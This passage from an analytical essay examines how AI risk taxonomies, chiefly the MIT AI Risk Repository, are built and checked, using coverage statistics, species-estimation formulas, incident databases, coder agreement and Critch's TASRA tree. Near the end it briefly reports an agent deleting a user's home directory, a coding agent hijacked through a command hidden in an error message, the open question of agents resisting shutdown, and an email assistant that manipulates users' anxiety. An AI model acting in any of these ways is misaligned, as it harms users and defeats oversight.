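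| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% |

The 2025 figures were almost the same, with 31% instead of 30% for "other" under intent.

Each question puts every risk in exactly one category because any risk that doesn't fit exactly one of the two main answers goes into "other". That includes risks with some third cause, risks that the original author described too vaguely, and risks to which both main answers apply, as with the misled voter.

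Combining "both", "neither" and "unclear" in one category loses information. Someone who wants to know how many risks involve an AI's own decisions can tell only that the share is between 42% and 62%. Separate categories for the three cases would answer this question and still be exhaustive and non-overlapping.

The loss grows when the three questions are combined. About half of the risks have a definite answer to all three. The other half have "other" as the answer to at least one question, and 8% of all risks have it for all three.

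### Seven domains

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject. The shares below come from the 2025 version:

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 49% |
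| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 75% |

Anyone who cites a subdomain should use its name, because the numbering differs between sources. The paper numbers weapons 4.2 and fraud 4.3, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the project's public web page, reverses them.

Slattery and colleagues state that the domains are not mutually exclusive. Their example is AI-written disinformation, which belongs under both misinformation and malicious use. The coders still put each risk in the single subdomain that seemed most relevant. The database therefore looks like a partition only because the coders resolved every overlap by hand.

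The taxonomy reserves "false or misleading information" for inadvertent errors and puts deliberate falsehoods under malicious use. A reader who sees 4% for misinformation might therefore think that few authors worry about AI spreading falsehoods, when many of those worries are counted under malicious use.

The example also shows that the two taxonomies are not independent, because intent is part of the causal taxonomy and also determines which domain a falsehood belongs to. In the 2025 version, between 81% and 90% of the risks in each malicious-use subdomain are intentional, as the domain's name almost implies.

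Dangerous capabilities are harder to place. This subdomain covers abilities, such as developing weapons, that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI systems or a malfunction. A system that could help a terrorist design a virus fits this subdomain and the one for weapons and mass harm equally well, so two careful coders could easily disagree about where to put it. MIT researchers also sort incident reports and governance documents into these subdomains, so the same difficulty arises with those.

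### How much the categories cover

In the 2025 version, the team could code 86% of the extracted risks with the causal taxonomy and 87% with the domain taxonomy. These percentages do not measure how complete the taxonomies are.

The team left 222 of the 1,612 entries uncoded in the causal taxonomy. In 135 cases the source gave too little information, and the other 87 entries did not meet the team's definition of a risk, so neither group reveals a gap in the taxonomy. The team coded the remaining 86%, but this is not strong evidence that the taxonomy is complete, because the team had changed the categories until these risks fitted, which doesn't show that the categories would fit other risks.

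An item can also count as coded when it fits its subdomain badly. One framework in the pool, by Coghlan and Parker (2023), is about how AI harms nonhuman animals. The only subdomain that the 2025 version records for it is environmental harm, whose definition mentions the energy use of data centers and the materials and carbon footprint of hardware. A self-driving car that fails to brake for a dog has nothing to do with any of these. The entry counts towards the 87%, but it looks more like a gap in the taxonomy that the coding missed.

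On average, each framework covers about eight of the combined scheme's 24 subdomains. In the 2026 version, the broadest framework covers 20 (83%). Gipiškis and colleagues wrote it in 2024 to support standards for general-purpose AI. It omits unequal performance across groups, the pollution of the information ecosystem, the devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare.

The 2025 version is inconsistent about which framework covers the most subdomains. Its summary lists Gabriel and colleagues, with 19 subdomains or "70%", although 19 out of 24 is 79%. A table later in the same document lists 16 for Gabriel and colleagues and 19 for Gipiškis and colleagues. The summary probably combines an old name and percentage with a new count, since there were previously 23 subdomains and 16 out of 23 is 70%. The table marks 20 subdomains for Gipiškis and colleagues but gives a total of 19, apparently because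 the total omits the newest subdomain. Another framework is marked only for that subdomain and has a total of zero.

Although individual frameworks have low coverage, Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy and a 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues together touch all 24 subdomains in the 2025 coding. This is less surprising given that the scheme grew out of the first, and Uuk and Slattery are authors of both the second and the repository. Still, it suggests that someone who wants a broad checklist could read two well-chosen documents and miss little at this level of detail.

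### The missing category for interacting systems

The framework with a total of zero is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025). It covers what can go wrong when several AI systems interact. They may fail to coordinate despite sharing a goal, come into conflict, or collude, for instance to fix prices.

One of its examples involves driving models that have learned to make way for emergency vehicles, some by American conventions and some by Indian ones. When the two kinds drive together, they block the ambulance in 77.5% of scenarios. Neither kind need be defective, since each might do well among models of its own kind, and nobody is misusing them. None of the 23 subdomains in the first release fit well with a failure that arises only from interactions between systems.

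The 2025 version has a 24th subdomain, "multi-agent risks". A report by Hammond and colleagues almost certainly prompted it, because the subdomain's description closely follows the report and is the only one recorded for it. A strict reading of the rule against documents about one category of risk would have excluded the report. Such specialized documents may be the most likely to expose a gap, because people who write general surveys tend to start from the headings of earlier ones.

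The 2025 coding records multi-agent risks in just three documents, the 61st, 62nd and 63rd that the team added to the database. It seems more likely that the coders applied the new label only to new documents, leaving earlier mentions in other subdomains, than that none of the first 60 frameworks covered interacting systems. The number of documents in a new category is weak evidence of how common a risk is until someone checks the older documents for it.

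### Saturation

Researchers who build categories from documents often stop at saturation, the point where new documents no longer lead to new categories. Nickerson and colleagues use a version of this rule, requiring that the last round add nothing. The repository looks close to saturated. The first 43 frameworks led to 23 subdomains, and the next 22 led to one more. The nine from December 2025 led to none, even though they included one on robots and one on AI systems that conduct scientific research.

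This is better evidence than the 87%, because the later frameworks played no part in shaping the first 23 subdomains. Still, saturation depends on how broad the categories are. The seven domains have not changed since the first 100 risks, but a taxonomy with a single category for all harms would be saturated after one document. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers nearly any failure of a system to do its job, so few new failures are likely to need a new category.

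Saturation also depends on how people search. One of the team's rules for screening records was to stop after 50 irrelevant ones in a row. When they reached that point, they had found only three of four key papers they already knew about. The program had ranked the fourth several thousand records further down, which the team attributed to a bug. After switching to a different model, they found the paper within the first two records. If they hadn't already known about it, they would have had no reason to suspect that the search had missed anything.

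### Estimating the number of unseen categories

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest but have seen only some of them. They can use statistical methods to estimate how many they have missed from how often the rare species turn up. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all.

I. J. Good published one method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Let *n* be the number of observations and f₁ the number of species seen exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is a new species is

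P(new) ≈ f₁ / n

If an ecologist has seen 100 birds, and four species appeared only once, the next bird has about a 4% chance of belonging to an unseen species.

Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, estimates how *many* species are still unseen. It also uses f₂, the number of species seen exactly twice:

unseen species ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

If two of the ecologist's species appeared twice, the estimate is 16 / 4 = 4 more species.

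The formula comes from a short argument. Suppose that sightings of each species follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, with an average of λ sightings for that species. The expected number of species seen zero times, once and twice is then

f₀ = Σ e^(−λ), f₁ = Σ λe^(−λ), f₂ = Σ λ²e^(−λ) / 2

where each sum runs over all the species. A standard result, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, implies that f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂. Dividing by 2f₂ shows that f₀ is *at least* f₁² / (2f₂). Chao1 is therefore a lower bound. An answer of zero means "at least zero", which nobody doubted.

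When f₂ is zero the formula fails, so statisticians often use a corrected version:

unseen species ≈ f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

To apply this to the repository, treat each subdomain as a species and each framework that mentions it as a sighting. In the first 43 frameworks, AI welfare appeared once, no subdomain appeared exactly twice, and the rest were more common. So f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0, and the corrected formula gives

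(1 × 0) / (2 × 1) = 0

The estimate for the first release was that no subdomains were missing, and then multi-agent risks turned up. With all 74 frameworks, f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, and the answer is zero again. (For yes-or-no lists like these there is a variant, Chao2, which gives the same two answers.)

The Good-Turing estimate was a little better. The first 43 frameworks mention subdomains 319 times, counting each subdomain once per framework, so the estimated chance that the next mention would be of a new subdomain was about 1/319, or 0.3%. In the following 22 frameworks, three of the 217 mentions, or 1.4%, were of multi-agent risks. The estimate was too low by a factor of more than four, though three mentions are too few to prove much.

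### Why the estimates mislead

Both methods assume that observations are independent, but people who write AI frameworks read one another's work. In the 2025 version, 20 of the 65 documents were narrative literature reviews and seven were systematic reviews. The pool also contains three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, and the 2021 and 2022 ones are coded to the same 13 subdomains.

Copying makes rare categories look more common. Suppose 20 independent frameworks yield 24 categories, of which six appear once and three appear twice. The corrected Chao1 estimate is (6 × 5) / (2 × 4), or nearly four unseen categories. If a literature review then repeats four of the six rare categories, two categories appear once and seven appear twice, and the estimate drops to (2 × 1) / (2 × 8), or about an eighth of a category. The list now looks almost complete, even though the review added no information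 about AI.

A forest's species are also fixed before an ecologist counts them, whereas Slattery and colleagues drew the boundaries of their subdomains after seeing the risks. People who build categories this way look for recurring themes and tend to put a one-off risk in the nearest existing category, which removes the singletons that the estimates depend on.

For example, Coghlan and Parker's framework, the 44th in the database, covers harm to animals. If the team had given this subject its own subdomain, and no earlier framework had mentioned it, two subdomains would have had one mention each and none would have had two. The formula would then have given (2 × 1) / (2 × 1) = 1 missing subdomain, so one coding decision can move the estimate from zero to one. One more subdomain did turn up later, but the estimate would have matched this only by luck.

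The team also sampled documents rather than individual risks. Of the first 43 documents, 41 had codable risks, so for finding gaps, the sample of 777 risks is closer to a sample of 41. In the 2025 version, multi-agent risks make up 3% of all risks. If the team had drawn 777 risks independently from a population with that share, the chance of getting no multi-agent risks would have been 0.97⁷⁷⁷, or about one in 19 billion. But only about 5% of documents mention multi-agent risks, so the chance that all 41 would miss them is 0.95⁴¹, or 12%.

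Even 41 independent documents could cover only what people were writing about at the time. That subject matter can change faster than the species in a forest. Between the first release and the 2025 version, companies began to sell AI agents that act on their own and sometimes deal with one another, and more researchers took up the subject. A formula based on documents from before 2024 could not have estimated the effect of these changes.

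### One coder per risk, and mostly the same sources

Three team members coded risks, but each risk was coded by only one of them, who consulted the others where it seemed necessary. For the domain taxonomy, one person coded all of the first 777 risks. Without a second, independent coder, the team could not calculate inter-coder agreement, which is how often people classifying the same items separately choose the same category. The team did measure agreement when selecting documents. Two members agreed on 21 of 23 trial records and on all the full texts they both read. But deciding whether a paper contains a taxonomy is much easier than deciding whether a risk belongs under dangerous capabilities or weapons.

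This would be a smaller problem if the subdomains were exclusive, since the definitions would then settle most cases. Because the subdomains overlap, the shares partly reflect one person's habits. A second coder could estimate how much with little work, by classifying a random sample of 200 risks without seeing the original codes.

The sources are more alike than their number suggests. The team considered only documents in English. Nearly half of the 74 in the 2026 version have a corresponding author in the United States (22) or the United Kingdom (14), and 11 have one in China. The 2025 version notes that the companies that build the most capable models have contributed few frameworks, with Google DeepMind the main exception. These companies presumably know about some failures that outsiders don't. Of the 74 documents, 32 do not explain in any detail how their authors arrived at their categories.

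A category can depend on a single paper. Among the first 43 frameworks, only a 2016 conference paper by Meek and colleagues included AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could have experiences and be mistreated. If the search had missed that paper, the first release would probably have had 22 subdomains instead of 23, and the other 42 documents would have given no sign that one was missing. Other risks may well be absent from every published framework. The repository can't reveal them, because it measures completeness relative to other lists. Finding them takes evidence from outside the frameworks or a logical argument.

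### Mentions and importance

Tables of percentages invite readers to treat the biggest number as the biggest problem. The repository gives two percentages for each subdomain, and they often disagree about which of two risks comes first. These are from the 2025 version:

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% |
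| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |

Toxic content accounts for a larger share of the risks than weapons but appears in a much smaller share of the documents. Multi-agent risks account for about three times the share of risks that competitive dynamics does, but appear in only about a quarter as many documents.

A category's share of the risks depends heavily on how finely authors divide their subjects. An author who lists hate speech, profanity, violence and pornography separately adds four entries for toxic content, while one who writes "weapons of mass destruction" adds a single entry for something that could kill millions. The nine frameworks of April 2025 contributed about 67 entries each, nearly four times the average for the first 43, so each has nearly four times as much influence on the percentages. In the budget example, splitting a category raised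 its share because people leaned towards an even division, but here it raises the share simply by adding entries to the count.

The share of documents avoids this because each framework counts once, however long its list is. It measures how many authors thought a subject worth a heading, which can reflect real concern, but also fashion, ease of study, or what the last review included.

Slattery and colleagues describe AI welfare as "relatively underexplored", which is a fair description of the literature. Deciding whether the subject deserves more money or less also requires some idea of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. An expert who reviewed the causal taxonomy suggested recording severity and probability, since policymakers would want them, but the team left this for future work. It would be hard to do because most entries are a heading and a few sentences of description,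 and few of the original authors tried to estimate severity or probability.

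## Checking taxonomies against incidents, complaints and official lists

To find out what a taxonomy lacks, someone has to compare it with something outside it, such as an official list of risks, users' complaints or incident reports. The comparison has to start from the outside source and check whether each item has a place in the taxonomy, because starting from the taxonomy only exposes gaps in the source. Suppose a taxonomy has two categories, privacy and bias, and an official list has privacy, bias and copyright. Someone who looks for each of the taxonomy's categories on the list will find both. They will discover that the taxonomy lacks copyright only if they look for each of the list's risks in the taxonomy.

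### An official list

In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, present a taxonomy with 10 categories and 70 subcategories. They looked for its eight public categories in 18 outside frameworks. Then they looked for a place in their own taxonomy for each of the twelve risk areas in NIST AI 600-1, a 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These areas include false statements ("confabulation"), data privacy, environmental impacts and information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The guide suited this check because it is a short, closed list from an agency with no stake in the result, and because it sorts risks by what can go wrong, as the Eticas taxonomy does.

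Seven of the twelve areas had a direct counterpart, four had a partial one, and intellectual property had none. Coverage is 58% if only direct matches count and 92% if partial matches count in full.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues follow a rule they call "named gaps over weak matches". They list intellectual property as a gap instead of filing it under their subcategory for leaks of sensitive information, which covers a company's confidential data. An auditor testing for leaks wouldn't check whether a chatbot reproduces a chapter of a published novel, because the text isn't confidential. With the gap named, users can see that they need another framework for copyright. MIT's coders accepted a weak match when they filed harm to animals under environmental harm, which raised the coverage figure and hid the gap.

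The Eticas team also argues that an audit of a system cannot measure copyright and patent issues. If so, they are outside the taxonomy's domain, and leaving them out isn't really a gap. This argument is only partly convincing, because the company's method already tests how often a model repeats personal data from its training. A similar test could use passages from novels, although a court would have to decide whether the copying was unlawful.

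A check like this also cannot detect a gap that the outside list shares. The Eticas taxonomy has a category for AI agents, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues found no counterpart in the 2024 guide. If the Eticas taxonomy had lacked that category too, the twelve results would have been the same.

### Similar wording and overlapping categories

Comparing a taxonomy with a list tests for gaps. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks of AI agents at work, tests for overlaps by measuring how similar its category definitions are. The researchers had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong in 2,078 real job tasks and added 233 documented incidents and failures. They then extended an existing taxonomy until everything fitted, which produced 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

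Their measure, cosine similarity, requires turning each definition into a list of numbers. In the simplest version there is one number for each word in the vocabulary, which is 1 if the definition contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. For two lists *a* and *b*,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Scores range from 0 for two definitions with no words in common to 1 for two with the same words. "Loss of worker skills" and "loss of company money" share one of their three main words, so they score 1 / (√3 × √3) = 0.33. La Malfa and colleagues gave less weight to words that many definitions use, which would lower the score for a shared "loss". The average similarity between their categories was 0.01.

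Different words can mean the same thing, as "skill erosion" and "deskilling" do, so the team repeated the test with a language model that assigns similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. This time the average was 0.24, and the team concluded that the categories were distinct in meaning as well as vocabulary.

A low average similarity can hide pairs of categories that are near-duplicates. Fifteen categories make 105 pairs. If ten pairs had a similarity of 0.9 and the other 95 had 0.17, the average would still be 0.24.

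A bigger problem is that definitions can differ in wording and meaning and still cover the same event. Suppose an AI agent misreads a patient's chart and recommends twice the right dose. A nurse who has stopped checking the agent's advice gives the drug, the patient is injured, and the hospital pays compensation. This incident fits four categories in the workplace taxonomy: erroneous action, capability erosion, physical risk and financial loss. Their definitions are clearly different, but the categories overlap because some describe what the agent did and others describe what happened to people or the organization, much as the chatbot's wrong polling date fitted three categories.

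Categories with similar definitions don't necessarily overlap. "Harm that someone intended" and "harm that nobody intended" have nearly identical wording, but no harm can be both. Text similarity helps find accidental duplicates in a long list, but to test whether categories are exclusive, someone has to classify actual cases and be allowed to choose more than one category for each.

La Malfa and colleagues also looked for their 15 categories in ten earlier classifications. Discriminatory outcomes had a full match in nine of them, manipulative behaviour by agents in only two, and operational failures and strategic failures in none. This is good evidence that the earlier lists cover little of what happens to organizations. The comparison can't show what the new taxonomy lacks, because it only looks for that taxonomy's own categories. Privacy, for example, is not one of the 15, so the comparison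 has no row that could show it is missing.

The documented incidents were more informative, even though incidents and failures together made up less than 3% of the material. The team created a category for geopolitical and security risks to cover some of the incidents, and none of the 8,356 generated scenarios belonged in it.

In a usability test, 26 workers sorted 130 cases using the new taxonomy, an earlier one for generative AI, and MIT's seven domains, with the option to answer "no good fit". They found a category for 96% to 98% of the cases with each taxonomy, so the three were almost equally complete by this measure. With MIT's domains, however, 52% of the answers fell in one category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". High coverage is therefore not very informative unless the cases are also spread over several categories.

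### Complaints on Reddit

Expert lists might omit harms that ordinary users notice. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for such harms in posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million. It then extracted short descriptions of the harms, merged them into 43,000 concepts, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing taxonomy.

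They tested the filter on 50 posts that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected. The published accuracy figures imply that 35 of the selected posts really were about AI harms, and that one of the rejected posts was too. Rowe and colleagues report from this that the filter catches 97% of relevant posts. That is true of the 100 posts in the test, but the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected. If one in 50 of the 5.2 million rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 of them and caught nearer 80%. (With only one such post in the test, this estimate is very rough.)

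Two researchers then checked whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each of MIT's 24 subdomains. They judged that it covered 13, partly covered eight and did not cover three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and AI welfare. Those partly covered included multi-agent risks and AI systems pursuing their own goals. MIT puts cyberattacks and weapons in one subdomain, but the Reddit taxonomy covers only cyberattacks.

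The dataset included a few posts on the missing subjects, but too few to form their own category. Keeping only the most common concepts suits a study of what bothers users, but it discards the rare concepts most likely to reveal gaps. Reddit users also tend to be young, male and American, and more than 70% of the posts describe a harm to the person writing. Someone who loses a job to AI may post about it, but hardly anyone posts about being personally harmed by the growing concentration of power.

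Starting from MIT's list can show only what the Reddit taxonomy lacks. For gaps in MIT's taxonomy, Rowe and colleagues give four examples of harms that they say it doesn't contain:

- unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms;
- use of people's data for training without their consent;
- the extra work that employees face when managers adopt AI too early;
- grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

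Most of these are finer detail, not real gaps. In the researchers' own comparison table, the gig-work subcategory matches two of MIT's subdomains, and the training-data subcategory matches another. The subcategory that includes premature adoption partially matches competitive dynamics.

Grief over a lost AI companion has no match in the table and is the best candidate for a gap. MIT's definition of overreliance mentions emotional dependence, but it describes harm from using a system, and this harm comes from taking the system away. About 8,500 posts concern this grief, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a popular model, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. An expert may well have thought of this harm, but it apparently wasn't prominent enough in any of the 74 frameworks for MIT's coders to give it a category.

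### Developers, researchers and the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers warn about, what researchers write about and what the news reports. The developers' warnings come from model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The team collected 461,181 cards, of which only 14% had a section on risks. Most of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had not filled in the template, and 96% were exact copies of another section. Removing duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks.

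For the comparison, they used all 37,401 mentions of risks in the cards, 967 risks from an early version of MIT's repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. These are the shares in each of MIT's domains:

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, or system safety and failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
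| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents. The warning "outputs realistic faces" on one model card gives little indication of harms such as a deepfake video used to cheat immigrants out of thousands of dollars.

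This conclusion seems fair for developers but is weaker for researchers, because the columns count different things. A researcher's list of risks includes fraud once, however many frauds there are, while a database gets a new entry for each reported fraud. A list can therefore cover fraud well and still give it a small share. The developers' column, though, counts a warning each time it is copied, so a few widely copied texts can dominate it.

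The table also can't reveal a gap in MIT's domains, because the language model had to put every incident into one of the seven. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a check that avoids this problem. Three language models independently sorted 6,639 reports, mostly of security flaws, into 20 entries from an expert-made list of security risks, and could answer "out of scope" when none fitted. Someone still has to read the out-of-scope reports. Some, such as one about a biased hiring tool, aren't about security and don't show a gap in the list, but any security risk among them would.

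### How incident databases classify events

Counting incidents requires a definition of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that definitions differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but didn't, and treats the question as unresolved.

 

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools 1,901 incidents from three databases and includes only harm that occurred. It counts a harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits and fines. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same event, the paper keeps them separate, because this at worst leaves a duplicate, while a wrong merge would erase an incident. That is the right choice for finding gaps, where duplicates do no harm, but it can inflate the shares of widely reported events.

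The AI Incident Database leaves responsibility for each taxonomy to the people who contributed it. For MIT's taxonomy, Simon Mylius generated the classifications automatically. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives counts for 988 incidents, which can be set beside the shares of published risks in MIT's 2026 repository:

| | Published risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the main cause | 42% | 71% |
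| A human is the main cause | 38% | 28% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |

Almost all the incidents in the database happened after deployment, as expected, since journalists rarely see failures inside laboratories. "Other" is the answer for 20% to 30% of published risks on each question, but for only about 1% of incidents. This may be because a report of an actual event gives details that an abstract description leaves out, or because the automatic classifier seldom chooses "other".

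MIT's own tracker of the same incidents uses a different scale for harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, using five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of these kinds come from an earlier taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group in Washington. The tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation, which suggests that the original ten left gaps.

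The 13 kinds of harm work as facets, so a deepfake scam can count as both financial and psychological harm. This means the counts for different kinds of harm overlap. The lowest severity level also combines incidents that did negligible harm of a given kind with incidents that did none, so readers can't count how many incidents did any harm of that kind.

The scale rates single incidents, so it does not capture diffuse harms, which build up across many events. If 1,000 companies each use AI to avoid replacing ten employees who leave, there are 10,000 fewer jobs, but no company has fired anyone and there is no event to report. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a later version of the tracker's data, in which socioeconomic and environmental harms account for 24 of 1,498 incidents, or 1.6%. These harms make up nearly a fifth of the risks in published frameworks.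 The difference reflects what can become a news story more than which harms are common.

### Agreement between coders

All of these counts depend on someone's judgment of where an incident belongs. If two people often disagree, the categories may overlap or their definitions may be vague. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but two people who guess will also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

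κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents involves malicious use:

| | Coder B: malicious | Coder B: not malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: malicious | 30 | 10 |
| Coder A: not malicious | 10 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 incidents, and each calls 40% of them malicious. If they labeled incidents at random at that rate, both would say "malicious" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and "not malicious" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

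Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most incidents, if one answer is much more common than the others. If each coder finds five incidents involving weapons among the 100, but never the same ones, they still agree on the other 90. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. This low value is useful because it reflects the coders' failure to agree on any weapons incident. In other cases, a low kappa is misleading. When Rowe and colleagues checked how well the language model had identified who was harmed, one researcher accepted all 14 of its answers and the other accepted 12. They agreed 86% of the time, yet kappa was zero. Gwet's AC₁, a statistic less sensitive to lopsided answers, was 0.84 for the same judgments.

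Published figures for how often raters agree about AI incidents vary a lot. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.56 between people judging whether incidents matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles. The average between a language model and the people was 0.69, but there were at most six pairs of human raters, so the difference may be due to chance. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers judged which work tasks an incident involved, and their agreement was 0.89. A language model's agreement with their consensus was 0.76, and rose to 0.97 after the team improved its instructions. The team measured that improvement on the same 100 incidents, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

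It isn't clear whether coders find harms or causes harder to classify. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers applied a taxonomy of security incidents to five cases and disagreed most about the harm, partly because two of them knew less about the subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, reports better agreement on harms than on what had failed. MIT's tracker has no published agreement figure yet, only a statement that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is not a demanding standard if two experts reach only 0.56.

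Editors of the AI Incident Database found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement over CSET's taxonomy but did not eliminate it, partly because the people classifying incidents have different cultural and personal experiences (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024).

 

Disagreement between coders can also reveal problems in a taxonomy. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) calculates Krippendorff's alpha for each incident. This relative of kappa works for any number of coders, and the paper treats low values as a sign of a gap, a conflict between categories or a contentious definition. Rao and colleagues found overlaps by accident when they compared a language model's coding of risks with MIT's manual coding. The two matched 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches were risks that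 fitted both the model's category and MIT's. One described AI-generated content that could spread false information, discriminate and leak private data.

High agreement between coders doesn't prove that categories are exhaustive and non-overlapping. Two coders who both follow the rule "if in doubt, choose malicious use" will agree about every deepfake scam, even if half of the scams also fit under misinformation. They can also agree to put an incident in a category that fits it poorly, so a gap in the taxonomy may not cause any disagreement.

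### Risks that have not happened yet

Even if the tracker's 1,498 incidents were a random sample of reported incidents and all fitted easily into the taxonomy, this would show only that fewer than about 0.2% of reported incidents fall outside it. A catastrophe could be among that 0.2%, or could be a kind of event that no database has recorded.

An empty category is equally hard to interpret. If a database contains no case of a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, the reason might be that current systems are no help, that safeguards have worked, that few people have tried, or that governments kept an attempt secret. Only the first would be a reason to worry less about the category, and it could stop being true with the next model.

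Small incidents can still show how a larger one might begin. One Reddit user in Rowe and colleagues' data came back to find that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another described a coding agent that ran a malicious command hidden in an error message, which gave a hacker access to the computer. These cases show that agents already take drastic actions nobody asked for, and that outsiders can hijack them. They don't show whether a more capable agent would resist being switched off, or how much damage it could do first. Small incidents are the strongest evidence about large ones when the same mechanism would cause both, as with an agent that has access to a power grid instead of one person's files.

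Near misses would help test a taxonomy because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Databases that include only harm that occurred leave them out, which keeps them from inflating the count of harms but removes some of the best evidence about future harms.

Written scenarios can describe harms that are missing from incident records, though perhaps not very novel ones. Capability erosion, a gradual harm of the kind that incident reports miss, accounts for 21% of the scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues generated with a language model. That percentage doesn't measure how often skills erode in real workplaces. A second language model gave the scenarios an average rarity rating of 1.3 on a five-point scale, while workers gave them 3.0. A model that learned from existing writing about AI will mostly repeat risks that somebody has already described, so its scenarios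 can miss the same risks as the published frameworks.

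## Critch's decision trees: completeness by logic

Incident reports and published lists reveal only gaps that somebody has already noticed. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to avoid this limit by deriving categories from questions, so that every possible case has a place before anyone thinks of it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) does this for harms to society, and *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) does it for events that kill nearly everyone. In a forum post announcing *TASRA*, Critch (2023) hoped the paper would make a good case for "using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks".

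### Six types of societal harm

TASRA's tree starts with a society-scale harm caused by AI. Up to five questions follow, all about the AI's creators.

The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for the technology. If there is no such group, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". Critch and Russell's example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes.

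If there is such a group, the next question is whether it expected the AI to have a major impact on society. If not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected". In one of the paper's stories, a free chatbot for people under stress does well in tests on individuals. Then more than half of people in their twenties start using it, whole groups of friends get the same advice, and many of them leave their jobs or colleges together.

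If the creators expected a major impact but not a substantial risk to society, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected". For example, a technology giant's email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about offending people, and after some years much of the population has become distrustful.

If the creators foresaw the risk but did not intend to harm anyone, the harm is Type 4, "willful indifference", as when a company keeps a profitable product going after its own employees warn that it harms users. If they did intend harm, the last question is whether they were acting for a government. If not, the harm is Type 5, "criminal weaponization"; if so, it is Type 6, "state weaponization".

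### Why every harm has a place

Write A for "yes" to the first question, B for "yes" to the second, and so on up to E. The types are then

- Type 1: not A
- Type 2: A, but not B
- Type 3: A and B, but not C
- Type 4: A, B and C, but not D
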